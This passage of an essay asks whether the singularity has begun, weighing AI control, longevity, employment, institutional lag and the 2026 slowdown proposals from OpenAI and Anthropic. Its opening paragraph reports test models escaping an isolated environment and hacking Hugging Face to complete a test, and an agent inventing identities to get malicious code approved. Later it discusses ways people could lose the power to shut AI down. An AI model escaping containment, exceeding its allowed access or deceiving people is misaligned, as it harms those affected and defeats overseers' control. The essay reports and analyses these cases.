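Vinge said the human era would end, which most naturally means that people would no longer decide what happens. Altman's July remark came days after an incident that seemed to be a step in that direction. According to ABC News, OpenAI was testing two models when they escaped an isolated environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get material to complete the test. Axios reports a similar case from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent built by Anthropic invented identities and tried to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. The evaluation was unusually permissive, and the agent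 did no known harm.

Marcus was unimpressed by the first case. A person at OpenAI had started the test, ordinary safeguards were missing, and a physical barrier between the computers and the internet would have prevented the attack. He accepted that companies control AI poorly, but he thought that was different from being unable to control it.

He is right that nobody in either case lost the power to switch the models off, but his explanation of why people keep them running is less reassuring. He blamed mainly greed, with companies speeding up instead of slowing down. Vinge thought the singularity was inevitable for a similar reason, that nobody could risk letting a competitor get there first. A company can switch off only its own models, not those of its competitors.

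People could lose the power to stop AI in two ways. First, a system might keep running after a government or company ordered it to shut down, which would be obvious within hours. Second, the countries and companies that wanted to stop might each find that they could no longer manage without AI or could not risk falling behind. That could take years to recognise, since everyone would still be able to turn their systems off. As of December 2026, the first has not happened outside tests. The second is harder to rule out, and the best evidence about it is whether any of the current proposals to slow down succeed.

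### Has human life changed its form?

In More's view, the human condition ends when ageing and inevitable death end, and there is no sign of this yet. Life expectancy has risen for decades, but mostly because fewer people die young, and nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. An adult's yearly risk of dying still doubles roughly every eight years. If that risk stopped rising with age, even in a small group of treated people, it would be the clearest sign that part of More's surge had begun.

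AI may help to bring this about, but designing a drug faster does not shorten its clinical trials. Sanders mentions rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with generative AI to treat a progressive lung disease. Insilico treated the first patient in its latest trial in September 2026. The trial will enrol 320 people and last a year. Altman expects big progress in biology next, but he admits that experts disagree about how much AI can speed up a science in which experiments are slow and data are scarce.

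Work has changed more, though unevenly. ABC News describes thousands of job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the months before July, while Marcus cites a report in the *Wall Street Journal* that some large employers want people back because AI costs too much or can't do the job. Todd's figure of 5.7 per cent means people did about nineteen out of twenty work tasks without AI at the end of 2025. The share done with AI has surely grown since. Altman has noticed more start-ups in which two or three founders direct a huge number of AI agents, which gives a few people far more power but still leaves some of the decisions to people.

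Altman predicts that AI will make things so cheap that GDP may fall while people live much better. If he is right, flat GDP would be little evidence that the threshold is far off. The share of the world's income that people earn by working, now roughly half, would be a better measure. If it fell to a few per cent, most people would live on what they owned or what others chose to give them, and would lose the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues think keeps governments and companies responsive.

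Von Neumann's threshold concerned whether people could adjust their institutions fast enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks institutions are falling behind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A legislature may spend four years on one law. Amodei points out that in four years AI progressed from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

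A gap in speed is a reason to expect institutions to fail, but it doesn't mean they have failed. In June 2026 an American executive order asked companies to show the government their models before release. People still make the decisions in courts, elections and armies. "Human affairs, as we know them" would have ended if governments could tax, legislate or make war and peace only by accepting what machines proposed. Officials might still sign the papers, so the test is how often they reject a machine's advice and what happens when they do.

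### Trying to hold the threshold off

Altman and Amodei both now want to slow AI down, which makes sense only if policy can still affect the threshold. If humanity had passed a point of no return in June 2025, Altman's limits would be eighteen months too late.

He and his colleague Greg Brockman set out the limits on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new level of ability.

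In the December interview Altman said he wanted people to be able to "understand and make good predictions about the future", because things we can't understand may also be harder to control. He called this a regretful conclusion, since by temperament he wants technology to go faster. He was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human help, would go well for people. Accounts differ on who would set the limits. Stanciuc describes an agreement among laboratories, while Sanders reports that Altman asked governments to impose them.

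Altman is in effect proposing to stop before Vinge's opaque wall. But how well people can predict a mind also depends on whether they know its goals, as with the chess master. An enormously capable AI with well-understood goals might make the future more predictable than a weaker one whose goals nobody knew. A cap on intelligence mainly protects people's ability to follow how things happen.

It is also unclear how anyone would measure the gap. OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as someone guessing the roll of an eight-sided die. Perplexity is useful for comparing models with each other but poor for comparing them with people, because language models have for years been better than people at guessing the next word. Downes concluded that the proposal was a fancy way of saying there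 are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a requirement to prove safety before each step could stop a company that failed to meet it, although the word "evolving" leaves much open to interpretation.

Altman doesn't think the limit has to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter". Sanders takes this to mean that people's understanding of AI will improve as the models do. If people instead got smarter by enhancing their brains, the limit would keep humanity from crossing Vinge's threshold until it had crossed More's.

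Amodei (2026) published his proposals on the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He wants laws that require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside them. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of AI development more generally. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

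*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

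The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the essay but thought it did not go far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the group's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate a slowdown.

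Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company can choose to wait when it expects to catch up afterwards, which would not have surprised Vinge. He claimed that the singularity will happen if it can, and he would have to reconsider that only if several rivals kept to a limit that each could profit from breaking.
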